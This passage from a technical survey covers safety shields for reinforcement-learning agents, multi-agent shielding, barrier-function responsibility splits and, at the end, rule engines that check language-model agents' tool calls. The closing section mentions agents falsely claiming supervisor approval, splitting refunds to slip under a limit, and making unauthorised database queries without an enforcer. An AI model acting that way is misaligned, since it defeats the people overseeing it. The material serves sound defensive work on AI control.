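The horizon $h$ is finite because even a rare failure becomes almost certain over unlimited time, which would make the shield nearly as strict as a worst-case one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that errors in an estimated model accumulate as the horizon grows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

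The threshold $\varepsilon$ limits the risk of one action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield does not enforce that assumption, so the risk over a whole mission can exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose a mission lasts four steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at each step the agent can choose a riskless action or one with an 8% chance of harm. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose the riskless one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps comes to harm with probability $1 - 0.92^4 \approx 0.28$, nearly three times the limit.

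*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a case of this kind and two ways to avoid it. The shield could keep a record of the risks already taken and refuse the second one. Such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, because past risks count against the agent even if they caused no harm. Or the shield could forbid the risky action altogether, but in other models that rule would block every action even though the agent could act safely. The article keeps the simple threshold despite its weakness.

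Without a time limit, a shield that checks each action separately can allow harm in almost every run. In an example from Cano Córdoba's thesis, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Suppose the first causes harm with probability 1% and otherwise ends the run safely, while the second causes harm with probability 10% and otherwise returns the agent to the choice. A shield that requires each action to preserve at least 90% of the best achievable chance of avoiding harm permits both. An agent that picks the second action 99% of the time causes harm in about 91% of runs.

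That shield uses a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues also use one, and their rule permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible risk. If some action is riskless, the rule permits only riskless actions, and if every action is dangerous, it becomes lenient. An absolute threshold stays strict in such states. For example, if the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.75 and the threshold is 0.6, an absolute rule permits only actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while Cano Córdoba's relative rule lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. But an absolute rule may permit no action in a bad state, so it needs a fallback.

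### Before the agent, after it, or instead of it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A post-shield receives the agent's choice, passes it on if the table permits it and otherwise replaces it. At 1.1 m, a pre-shield offers robot A only Brake, while a post-shield receives Go and sends Brake to the motors. The robot moves the same way in both cases because Brake is the only safe action. When several actions are safe, a pre-shield lets the agent choose among them, while a post-shield uses the designer's replacement rule to pick one if the agent's choice is unsafe.

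A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, even a network whose weights no longer change, but it can disturb training. If the network outputs Go but the shield makes the robot brake, the training algorithm may credit Go with the results of braking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the robot carried out.

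Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the training algorithm to treat an action that the shield rejected. It can penalise the action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second method gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even the penalty does not guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, which becomes a problem when engineers later retrain the agent or remove the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the agent rank several actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

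A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments will also converge with a shield if the shield always responds to the same situation in the same way, because the shield and the environment together then behave like an ordinary environment. This argument fails if the shield changes during training.

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed before shields, switches controllers instead of correcting single actions. It combines a powerful but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the verified controller before the system leaves the region in which that controller can keep it safe. Because this region depends on one particular way of acting, it can be no larger than the winning region, so Simplex may intervene earlier than a shield would. But engineers don't need a table of every safe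 action. At the crossing, the two regions coincide if the verified controller only brakes, and the module has to switch at 1.1 m.

Looking up a table takes little time, but some shields work on continuous sensor readings and must compute their answer at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this overhead on a simulated navigation task. They trained more than 250 agents and kept the five best. None of these collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. In a further measurement, their collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%, and the shield reduced all of them to zero. It overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions but ran at every step, with an overhead of 31 to 40 times. Corsi and colleagues therefore proved in advance for which inputs the network always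 acts safely, and switched the shield on only for the rest.

### Choosing the fallback

Most blocks happen inside the winning region, where a safe action exists and the designer only has to decide which one to use. The software library by Pranger and Könighofer leaves this choice to the user. The simplest rule is to apply a fixed safe action, such as braking. The shield can also apply the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the network scores highest. This last option disturbs the learned behaviour least.

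The table lists no safe action outside the winning region. A system can end up there because the model was wrong or because an accepted risk led to a bad outcome. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield permits the actions with the lowest risk, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests a predefined action such as braking or landing. If the designer specifies nothing, the shield's behaviour may be undefined. Cano Córdoba's thesis lists this among the limitations of its shields, which have no prescribed response when the real system deviates from the model.

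Stopping is a safe fallback only if nothing in the environment threatens a system that stands still. The water tank can overflow if its valve stays open and run dry if it stays closed. Alshiekh and colleagues also built a shield for the computer game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, so a shield that kept it in place would destroy it. A drone that hovers to avoid a collision uses up the battery it needs to reach a landing site.

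The crossing has a similar difficulty. If robot A brakes at 0.9 m, it stops 0.1 m past the edge, in B's path, and if it doesn't brake, it also enters. The specification covers only whether both robots enter, so while B is still approaching, the computation rates the two actions as equally bad. Braking is less dangerous for a person standing nearby, because A crosses the edge at about 0.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. To make the shield prefer braking, the designers would have to include impact speed in the specification. The shield of Jansen and colleagues, which compares probabilities, needs the same addition, because the probability of harm is the same for both actions.

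A fallback that always stops the system can also prevent it from ever finishing its task. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial remedy, in which the shield keeps the system out of states where the goal has become impossible. For example, it would keep a drone from being in mid-flight with too little battery left. This is enough if the agent keeps trying all the permitted actions, because it will eventually reach the goal. Otherwise the shield has to force progress at some point, and it may do so too early, even though the agent would have reached the goal by itself.

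### Acting on old observations

The computation so far assumes that the shield has the current state. Real sensors and networks deliver data late, and a shield that doesn't account for the delay may permit an action that was safe in the last observed state but no longer is.

On the dry floor, a delay in reporting robot A's own position does no harm if the shield records A's commands, because it can then calculate A's current position. A delay in information about B reduces the number of runs the shield permits. With no delay, the shield has received B's first two decisions when A reaches 1.1 m, and it permits 39 of the 81 runs. With a one-step delay, it has received only the first decision and permits 33 runs. With a two-step delay, it has received neither, so it has to stop A in every case and permits 27 runs.

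Cano Córdoba computes such shields by increasing the delay one step at a time. The first action after the last observed state may have moved the environment to any of several states. The shield for a delay of $d$ steps permits an action only if the shield for $d-1$ steps permits it in every one of those states. Each row of the table must now include the last observed state and every action taken since, so the table can grow exponentially with the delay.

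The thesis tests these shields in a grid world with four dead ends, where a robot collects treasures while a simulated child chases it. The post-shields in the table below replace a blocked action with the safe action expected to keep the robot the most moves away from any unsafe state. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. For a pre-shield, an intervention means the robot's preferred action was not on the list.

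| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures collected, post-shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, post-shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

Longer delays make the shield keep a larger distance from the child, so the robot collects fewer treasures. The pre-shield lets the robot choose among the safe actions, and the robot collects more treasures than with the post-shield. The post-shield steers the robot away from trouble, so fewer interventions are needed later. Cano Córdoba also tried replacing each blocked action with the one leading to states that stay safe under the longest delay. The results were similar because the two criteria usually select the same action, although the thesis proves that they can differ by any amount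 in specially constructed games.

A second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver approaching an intersection while another car came from the side. The model divided time into steps of 0.5 seconds and let each car accelerate, brake or coast. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds for no delay and 167 seconds for a delay of three steps. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario tested, and they braked earlier when the delay was longer. The model deliberately overstated the cars' acceleration and understated their braking, but the car still occasionally entered states for which the shield had no strategy, because the model rounds positions and speeds to a grid. No violation followed, but such states are a practical reason to define a fallback even for a shield with a proof.

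### What shields do for safety and learning in experiments

Early experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues used small simulated tasks. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a 15×9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first task and 0.6 seconds for the second. Unlike unshielded agents, shielded agents never received penalties for violations, and they tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the only variant to find the best path used a post-shield that received three ranked actions at a time and gave no penalty for corrections.

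In another test, a simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In Seaquest, the shield enforced the oxygen rule without changing the score. In the water tank test, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

Jansen and colleagues moved to larger models and to opponents that move at random. They estimated the opponents' behaviour from observations in small arenas and computed the risks over ten steps. To keep the computation feasible, they left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots remain in the game Pac-Man, and computed the shield piece by piece. Leaving out these details reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. After 300 training episodes with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with a shield and 4% without. With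 three ghosts it won 7% with a shield and 1% without, and with four ghosts it won no games either way. Looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, so the shield often allowed each move until no good move was left.

They also simulated a warehouse in which a forklift collects packages among other forklifts. The agent delivered everything without a collision in 16% of episodes with no shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, 59% with four crossings shielded and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings had little further effect. Engineers could therefore limit the computation to the crossings where most of the collision risk lies. However, a success rate of 71% is far below what a real warehouse needs.

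*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates both kinds of shield on simulated delivery drones. In one task, a second drone shared the airspace and was modeled as trying to collide. Averaged over five runs, the agent with a worst-case pre-shield had no collisions and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward, but it had collisions while learning.

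In the other task, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each grid cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The agents whose shields allowed some risk also learned faster and got a higher reward than the unshielded agent or the agent with threshold 0. The unshielded drone learned to fly through the narrowest gap. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew around the buildings and got a lower reward. A shield can therefore speed up learning by removing disastrous choices, but it can also slow learning or lower the final reward if it removes useful ones.

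Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 tests in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds, include the lava crossing described earlier, where each slippery tile pushed the agent north or south with probability 0.1. In a second environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. It received 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 if caught and lost 0.01 per step. The opponent followed a fixed route, but the model allowed it any move, and the shield used a threshold of 0.

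Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agents never learned to evade it, and their reward stayed low. In the drone task, by contrast, unshielded agents did eventually learn. The gain in learning speed therefore depends on how hard it is to learn to avoid the danger from experience. The safety result depends on the model, which matches the environment in these tests because the software generates it from the environment.

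## Shielding several agents at once

The shield computed for the crossing controls robot A and treats B as part of the environment. If learned agents steer both robots, the designers can restrict both. They then have to decide how many shields to build and what they may assume about the other robot when computing each shield.

### One shield for all, or one for each

A central shield receives every agent's chosen action and checks the combination. On the dry floor, with both robots at 1.1 m, it permits three of the four combinations and blocks only the one in which both robots choose Go. It permits all 45 collision-free runs, the most any safe shield can permit.

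With a central shield, every robot must send its state and its chosen action to one place every 0.1 s and wait for the answer. The shield's table also grows exponentially with the number of robots. If one robot has 100 possible states, two have 10,000 and ten have $10^{20}$. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a central shield for three cars in a row, only two of which it controlled. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it had done less than 3% of the work.

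Designers can keep shields smaller by giving each region its own, for example one per crossing. A robot joins a region's shield on entering the region and drops out of it on leaving. The size of these factored shields doesn't depend on how many robots the warehouse has, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that factoring makes a big difference only if few agents ever interact. A later variant, the dynamic shield, merges the shields of agents that come close to each other. It looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it doesn't guarantee safety after that.

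The remaining option is a separate shield on each robot, which can work without messages. If each robot can observe the other, and each shield must prevent a collision whatever the other robot does, each shield blocks its robot's third Go unless the other robot has already committed to a stop. Together the shields permit 33 runs. If both robots reach 1.1 m, both stop, although one stop would have been enough. If the robots cannot observe each other, each must always stop short of the crossing, which leaves only nine runs.

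### The circularity trap

The designers might try to recover the lost runs by computing each robot's shield on the assumption that the other robot yields. A's shield then permits Go at 1.1 m, and B's shield permits Go as well. Each computation is correct under its own assumption, but both robots enter the crossing. Together, the two shields permit all 81 runs, including the 36 collisions.

Designers can make this mistake without writing down an assumption. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with two agents that start at position 0 and may each move to position 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both are at 1. Each shield receives only its own agent's position. Suppose the designers count a position as safe if at least one safe state of the whole system contains it. Position 1 then counts as safe for each agent, because the other might be at 0. Both shields permit the move, so the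 system can reach the unsafe state.

The correct test is stricter. If $prj_i(s)$ is the part of the state $s$ that agent $i$ observes and $\phi$ is the set of safe states, then an observation $o$ counts as safe only if

$$\forall s :\; prj_i(s) = o \;\Rightarrow\; s \in \phi .$$

This removes the trap but brings back the overcautious shields. In some systems no shield passes the test. Brorholt and colleagues study a column of cars in which each controlled car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 m behind the car in front. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. A crash brings both cars to a standstill, after which neither can control its distance to the car ahead. No shield can therefore guarantee the distance for any car that has another behind it.

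### Promises in a fixed order

Human drivers get around this by relying on the driver behind to brake. Program verification has a formal version of the same idea, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one component may use a property that another component guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues adapt it to shields. To prevent circles, they number the agents and let each rely only on agents with lower numbers:

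1. The designers write a guarantee $\phi_i$ for each agent, so that all the guarantees together imply the specification.
2. A program computes the shield for agent 1 with no assumptions about the others.
3. For each later agent $i$, the program first removes from the environment model every action that the most permissive shield for $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1}$ would block. It then computes a shield for $\phi_i$ on what remains.

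At the crossing, the designers can put B first and have it guarantee that it always stops short. B can meet this guarantee on its own by braking at one of its first three decisions. Once the program has removed B's other courses of action from the model, no action of A can lead to a collision, so A's shield permits everything. The two shields permit 27 runs without any communication, and A can cross. If B can observe A, the designers can weaken B's guarantee to "stay out unless A has already committed to a stop". The shields then permit 39 runs, and the order still determines which agent yields.

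In the column of cars, the rearmost car guarantees that it won't hit the car in front, which relies on that guarantee to make its own, and so on up the column. To compare computing times, Brorholt and colleagues reduced the largest allowed distance from 200 m to 50 m, which made it feasible to compute a central shield for three cars. That shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a column of ten.

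They then trained agents to follow as closely as the shields allowed, with the summed distances as the cost. Since no car could be hit from behind, each car's experience depended only on the cars ahead, and the agents could learn one after another. This reached a cost of 26,435, while shielded cars that chose at random averaged 71,871. A single learner that controlled all nine cars under the same shields barely improved on random choice. Training without shields, with a penalty of 1,600 for each unsafe step, often ended with costs above 100,000. The best unshielded result was 16,854, better than any shielded one, but those cars drove very close together and risked crashing. The shielded cars had no violations in the evaluation.

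The other test was a simulated chemical plant in which ten production units feed each other and two consumers. The tanks must not overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of these two units cannot always meet its demand from its outside supplier alone, so its shield relies on the upstream units not running dry. Computing the shields took less than a second. Agents that learned in sequence reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner and 291 for the best unshielded agents.

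The method requires designers to think of suitable guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art" and leave its automation to future work. The proof also holds only while every agent meets its guarantee, which becomes a problem when engineers later change an agent.

### Certifying all the promises together

Some tasks have no workable order for the agents' promises. Suppose two robots carry a long pallet, and either end slips if the other end drops. Neither robot can promise to hold its end up unless the other does, so neither can go first. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such mutual reliance by checking all the promises in a single computation.

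They call a list of promises, one per agent, a contract. As for a single shield, the program combines the environment model with automata, here one per promise. It then looks for the largest set $W$ of states in which no promise is broken and each agent $i$ can receive a non-empty list of actions $R^i$ such that

$$\text{every combination } a \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \text{ leads only to states in } W .$$

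The contract is certified if the promises together imply the specification and the starting state lies in $W$. Each agent's shield is then its own list.

With both robots at 1.1 m, the lists {Go, Brake} for A and {Brake} for B pass this test. Allowing {Go, Brake} for both fails, because both robots could then choose Go at once. Mutual reliance is harmless because the program has checked every combination that the lists allow. The two shields from the trap would have failed this check.

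Several contracts may be certified, and they can differ greatly in how much useful behaviour they allow. During training, a selection algorithm tries each one for a few episodes and then favours those with the highest recent reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so safety never depends on which one it chooses. The agents must communicate occasionally during training to agree on the contract. After training they do not need to communicate, provided that each can work out its own list from its own observations.

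Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with 15 variants of learning algorithms. In three of the tasks, separate worst-case shields exist, and agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, approaching the reward of a central controller with a central shield. In the other three, no set of worst-case shields can enforce the specification. One of these is a warehouse where a robot without a load must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. In some states the blocking robot has no move that works whatever the carrier does, so the two must make compatible moves in the same step. In another task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. A worst-case shield has to keep the runner away from the doors, since the others might step off. The contract requires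 those two to stay on the plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

The search for contracts is wasteful, certifying only 22 of 12,001 candidates for the car task and 16 of 1,369 for the warehouse. The check also runs on the combined state of all the agents, so it loses much of the efficiency that made ordered promises attractive. The default versions of the six tasks have only two or three agents. The column of cars has two controlled cars with speeds up to 2 m/s, compared with nine controlled cars and 20 m/s in the work of Brorholt and colleagues.

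| Arrangement | Communication in use | Cost of computing it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central shield | All agents, at every step | Exponential in the number of agents | Whole system, with every safe combination permitted |
| One shield per region | Agents in the same region | Depends on the region; high if many agents meet | Whole system |
| Shields that merge when agents are close | Nearby agents | Moderate, with a short look-ahead | Only for the steps it looks ahead |
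| One worst-case shield per agent | None | Low | Whole system, but overcautious or impossible |
| One per agent, promises in order | None | Low | Whole system, if the designers find suitable promises |
| One per agent, promises certified together | None, if each agent can determine its own list | High, since the check covers the combined state | Whole system, for contracts that pass |

### Barrier functions and the weight gamma

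These shields choose among a finite number of actions. A robot that can set any speed often uses a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive exactly in the states that count as safe, and the controller must satisfy the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \;\geq\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The safety margin $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it nears zero, and may not shrink at all once it gets there. A system that starts safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe. The function qualifies only if some available action meets the condition in every safe state, so weak brakes can disqualify it.

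*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) uses the example of two agents on a line that must stay at least 1 unit apart. With $h = r^2 - 1$, where $r$ is the distance between them, and $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition limits their closing speed to $(r^2-1)/(2r)$. If the unit is a metre, they may close at no more than 1.33 m/s when they are 3 m apart, 0.75 m/s at 2 m and not at all at 1 m.

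A safety filter takes the action that the agent prefers and applies the nearest action that meets the condition. With two agents, however, the condition limits only their combined effect. It does not determine which of them should change course. Remy and colleagues settle this with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that A and B must together slow by 1 m/s, and that A slows by $a$ and B by $b$. The filter solves

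$$\min_{a,b}\; \gamma a^2 + (1-\gamma) b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 1 .$$

Substituting $b = 1 - a$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma a = (1-\gamma)(1-a)$, so $a = 1 - \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, A slows by 0.75 m/s and B by 0.25 m/s. The weight $\gamma$ penalises A's departure from its preferred speed, so a lower $\gamma$ makes A slow down more. The full filter also slightly penalises large control inputs and can violate the condition at a large penalty, so its split is not exactly $1-\gamma$ and it no longer guarantees safety. Remy and colleagues accept this because they use the filter to analyse behaviour.

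An equal split is not always sensible. If two robots approach a crossing symmetrically and slow by the same amount, they still arrive together, and the filter may keep slowing both until they stop.

If no central program computes both speeds, each robot needs a condition that it can meet alone. One solution is for each robot to assume the worst about the other. A and B then each slow by at least 1 m/s, which is at least twice as much in total as necessary. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start from an equal split and adjust it for each agent. They also call the adjustment $\gamma$, but here a positive value means more responsibility. In the example, +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B again give slowdowns of 0.75 and 0.25 m/s.

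The adjustments must add up to at least zero. If each robot's designers gave it an adjustment of −0.25, each robot would slow by 0.25 m/s, and their combined slowdown would be half of what safety requires. This is the same circularity trap as before, with speeds instead of Go and Brake.

### Learning the weights from human drivers

An autonomous car cannot assign an adjustment to a human driver, so researchers try to infer how people already divide the adjustments between them. Remy and colleagues used recordings of pairs of people who swapped lanes in a driving simulator. For each moment, they ran the filter with a trial value of $\gamma$, compared its output with what the drivers did, and changed $\gamma$ to reduce the difference. A small neural network computed $\gamma$ from the cars' relative position and speed. They designed the network so that exchanging the two cars exchanges their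 shares.

When the training data showed only a faster car coming from behind and overtaking, the network gave the faster car a larger $\gamma$, and thus less responsibility, consistent with the slower car yielding in the data. When both cars started side by side at equal speed, sometimes one went first and sometimes the other. The network gave both cars equal responsibility in every situation, which describes neither outcome.

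To handle such mixed behaviour, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained a model that outputs a probability distribution over weights. Their data were five minutes of drone-recorded traffic at one intersection. Nobody can observe the true $\gamma$, so they tested how well the weights predicted the cars' positions over the next second. Across five versions of the model, the average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 m, compared with 0.41 m when every driver was assumed to do what they prefer. A network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without weights, had an error of 0.14 m. The weights therefore make the predictions easier to interpret but less accurate, and this test does not show that they are the true ones.

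The method also needs to know what each driver would have preferred, which the researchers have to guess. In the intersection study, they assumed that every driver wanted to reach 10 m/s. Cosner and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a recording alone whether a driver braked because they wanted to or because safety required it.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what drivers do. In the simulator data, faster cars coming from behind tended to overtake rather than yield, so a robot that copied the learned weights would expect slower cars to make room for it. The recordings cannot show whether slower cars should do so.

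### Several duties at once

A robot in a crowd shares responsibility for a safety condition with each neighbour, and its responsibilities to different neighbours may conflict. Suppose three robots drive in single file, and each neighbouring pair must reduce its closing speed by 1 m/s. An equal split requires the middle robot to slow by 0.5 m/s for the robot in front and speed up by 0.5 m/s for the robot behind, but it cannot do both. The conflict disappears if the middle robot has no responsibility in either pair, and the front robot speeds up by 1 m/s while the rear one slows by 1 m/s.

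Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute such splits automatically. At each step, a linear program chooses the shares to maximize the smallest margin that any robot has for meeting its duties. They simulated fleets of 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a small square to random goals, in 160 tasks with identical vehicles and 160 with mixed ones.

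With equal shares, at least one vehicle had no action that met all its duties during about half of all control steps. For identical vehicles, this rate rose from 27% in fleets of six to 69% in fleets of twelve. Giving stronger vehicles larger shares hardly helped. The optimised shares reduced the rate to about 6%, close to that of a filter that controlled all the vehicles centrally. In mixed fleets, the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160, which is still 15% of runs. The linear program also needs the state of every vehicle at every step, so vehicles can apply their shares locally but can't compute them without fleet-wide information.

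Sah and Keshavan's method can also identify which pair of vehicles causes a conflict. Across 52 conflicts, relaxing the condition for that pair restored a workable solution 94% of the time. Relaxing it for the closest pair, or for pairs picked by other simple rules, worked only 4–6% of the time.

Another approach gives each duty to one robot instead of splitting it. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a global optimiser to assign every pair's duty to at least one of its two members, minimising the estimated total deviation from the preferred actions. In a simulation, 100 agents all reached their goals in 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when every agent reacted to every neighbour. The simulation placed no limit on acceleration, and the safety proof assumes that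 each agent can always fulfil all its duties. Sah and Keshavan criticise this assumption, and their results suggest that it often fails in dense traffic when acceleration is limited.

### A duty in advance, at somebody's cost

Responsibility in these filters is a duty to act before any harm occurs, whereas the counterfactual check identifies, after a harm, who could have avoided it. The two can therefore give different results. Suppose A slows by its 0.75 m/s, B ignores its own share, and they collide. A has done its duty, but the check still identifies A alongside B if A could have prevented the collision by slowing more. Cosner and colleagues also propose using the learned shares to analyse unsafe driving afterwards, which would make the duty a standard for judging conduct.

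Somebody also has to choose the weights, which determine how much each robot gives up for safety. With $\gamma = 0.25$, A gives up three times as much speed as B at every such encounter. If the two robots belong to different companies, A's owner gets slower deliveries because of this setting. Using an optimiser does not remove the choice, because the designers still decide what it should optimise. The linear program of Sah and Keshavan assigns more of the work to robots with room to spare. The assignment method of Autenrieb and colleagues assigns it to whichever robot loses least by yielding, so a robot that often loses least will often be the one that waits.

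## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A program can compute the shields described so far because it has an environment model, which gives the possible results of every Go and Brake. Nobody has such a model for a customer-service agent that pays refunds, changes bookings and sends emails. Its environment includes the customers, the company's database and every document it opens, so engineers can't define a game and compute its winning region.

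Shields can still control a language-model agent because the model doesn't carry out its own actions. It outputs the name of a tool and the arguments for it, such as an order number and an amount, and an ordinary program then makes the call. An enforcer between the two checks each proposed call against rules about that call and the earlier ones, and blocks it if it breaks a rule. A program can decide whether a call breaks a rule as long as the rule refers to recorded actions rather than the meaning of a text.

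### One rule on four calls

Suppose a shop forbids its agent to pay a refund above 100 euros without a recorded approval. Engineers can write this as a trigger, a condition and a response. According to Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, rules in AgentSpec, a rule language for language-model agents, have these three parts. The trigger is a proposed call to the refund tool. The condition is that the amount exceeds 100 euros and the history contains no approval. The response is to block the call and tell the agent why. In symbols, for a proposed call $a$:

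$$\text{refund}(a) \;\land\; \text{amount}(a) > 100 \;\land\; \neg\,\text{approved}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{deny}(a).$$

Here $\text{approved}(a)$ is true if a supervisor has already approved at least this amount for the same order.

| Proposed call | Does the trigger match? | Does the condition hold? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 58 | No | Not checked | Allow |
| 2. Refund 250 euros on order 58 | Yes | Yes, the history has no approval | Block and give the reason |
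| 3. Ask the supervisor to approve 250 euros for order 58 | No | Not checked | Allow, and record the supervisor's consent |
| 4. Refund 250 euros on order 58 | Yes | No, the history has an approval | Allow |

Calls 2 and 4 are identical, so a check that examines only the call could not treat them differently.

Small choices in the condition can let through refunds that the rule should block. If any approval counts, the supervisor's consent to 250 euros for order 58 also covers 900 euros for order 59. If the engine tests each amount separately, the agent can pay three refunds of 90 euros on one order, so the rule should test the order's total, including earlier refunds. The approval must also come from a tool that only the supervisor controls, because the agent may wrongly report that the supervisor agreed.

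A shield replaces a blocked action with a safe one from its table. A rule engine has no such table, so it usually returns the reason for the block, and the language model has to find another way to continue. In the example, the model asks for approval.

### Deterministic rule engines

Progent, another system of this kind, restricts tool calls through privilege policies that programmers write. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) classify both AgentSpec and Progent as deterministic, but point out that neither tracks which earlier events influenced a call, whereas their own system, FORGE, does.

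FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Programmers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases in which every query over a finite set of facts ends with one definite answer. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, whether directly or through any number of other messages and files. FORGE assumes that each message from the language model depends on the whole conversation the model received, so it sometimes blocks an email that did not use the confidential file.

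FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules derive a denial for it, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are true. Agent code that writes directly to a network connection, for example, falls outside the guarantee.

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a team of GPT-4.1 agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a database of drug labels, and approval did not carry over between sessions. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. FORGE blocked the premature attempts, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, but FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

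The rules themselves can be wrong. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but it may drop a clause or invent one, so Palumbo and colleagues require people to validate the result before use. Translation into other formal languages is also unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated plain English into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

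### Proving the plan or the policy

Two systems add proofs to the runtime check. Soteria proves that the agent's plan obeys the rules, and Tether proves that the rules have the properties their author wanted.

In Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *SOTERIA*, a language model first drafts formal specifications from the written policy and the descriptions of the tools. People then check the draft clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. For every task, a language model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions at the branches. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three things:

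1. Every tool call in the plan meets the tool's requirements.
2. The plan cannot get stuck halfway.
3. Every path through the plan satisfies the specifications.

If a proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. During execution, a monitor also checks each proposed call, so the specifications hold even if no proof succeeded or the agent departs from its plan.

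People check the specifications by reading them, without proving them correct. While auditing their results, He and colleagues had to correct some specifications and add missing ones. The proofs also rely on a description of what each tool returns. If a tool returns something that contradicts its description, Soteria stops the run.

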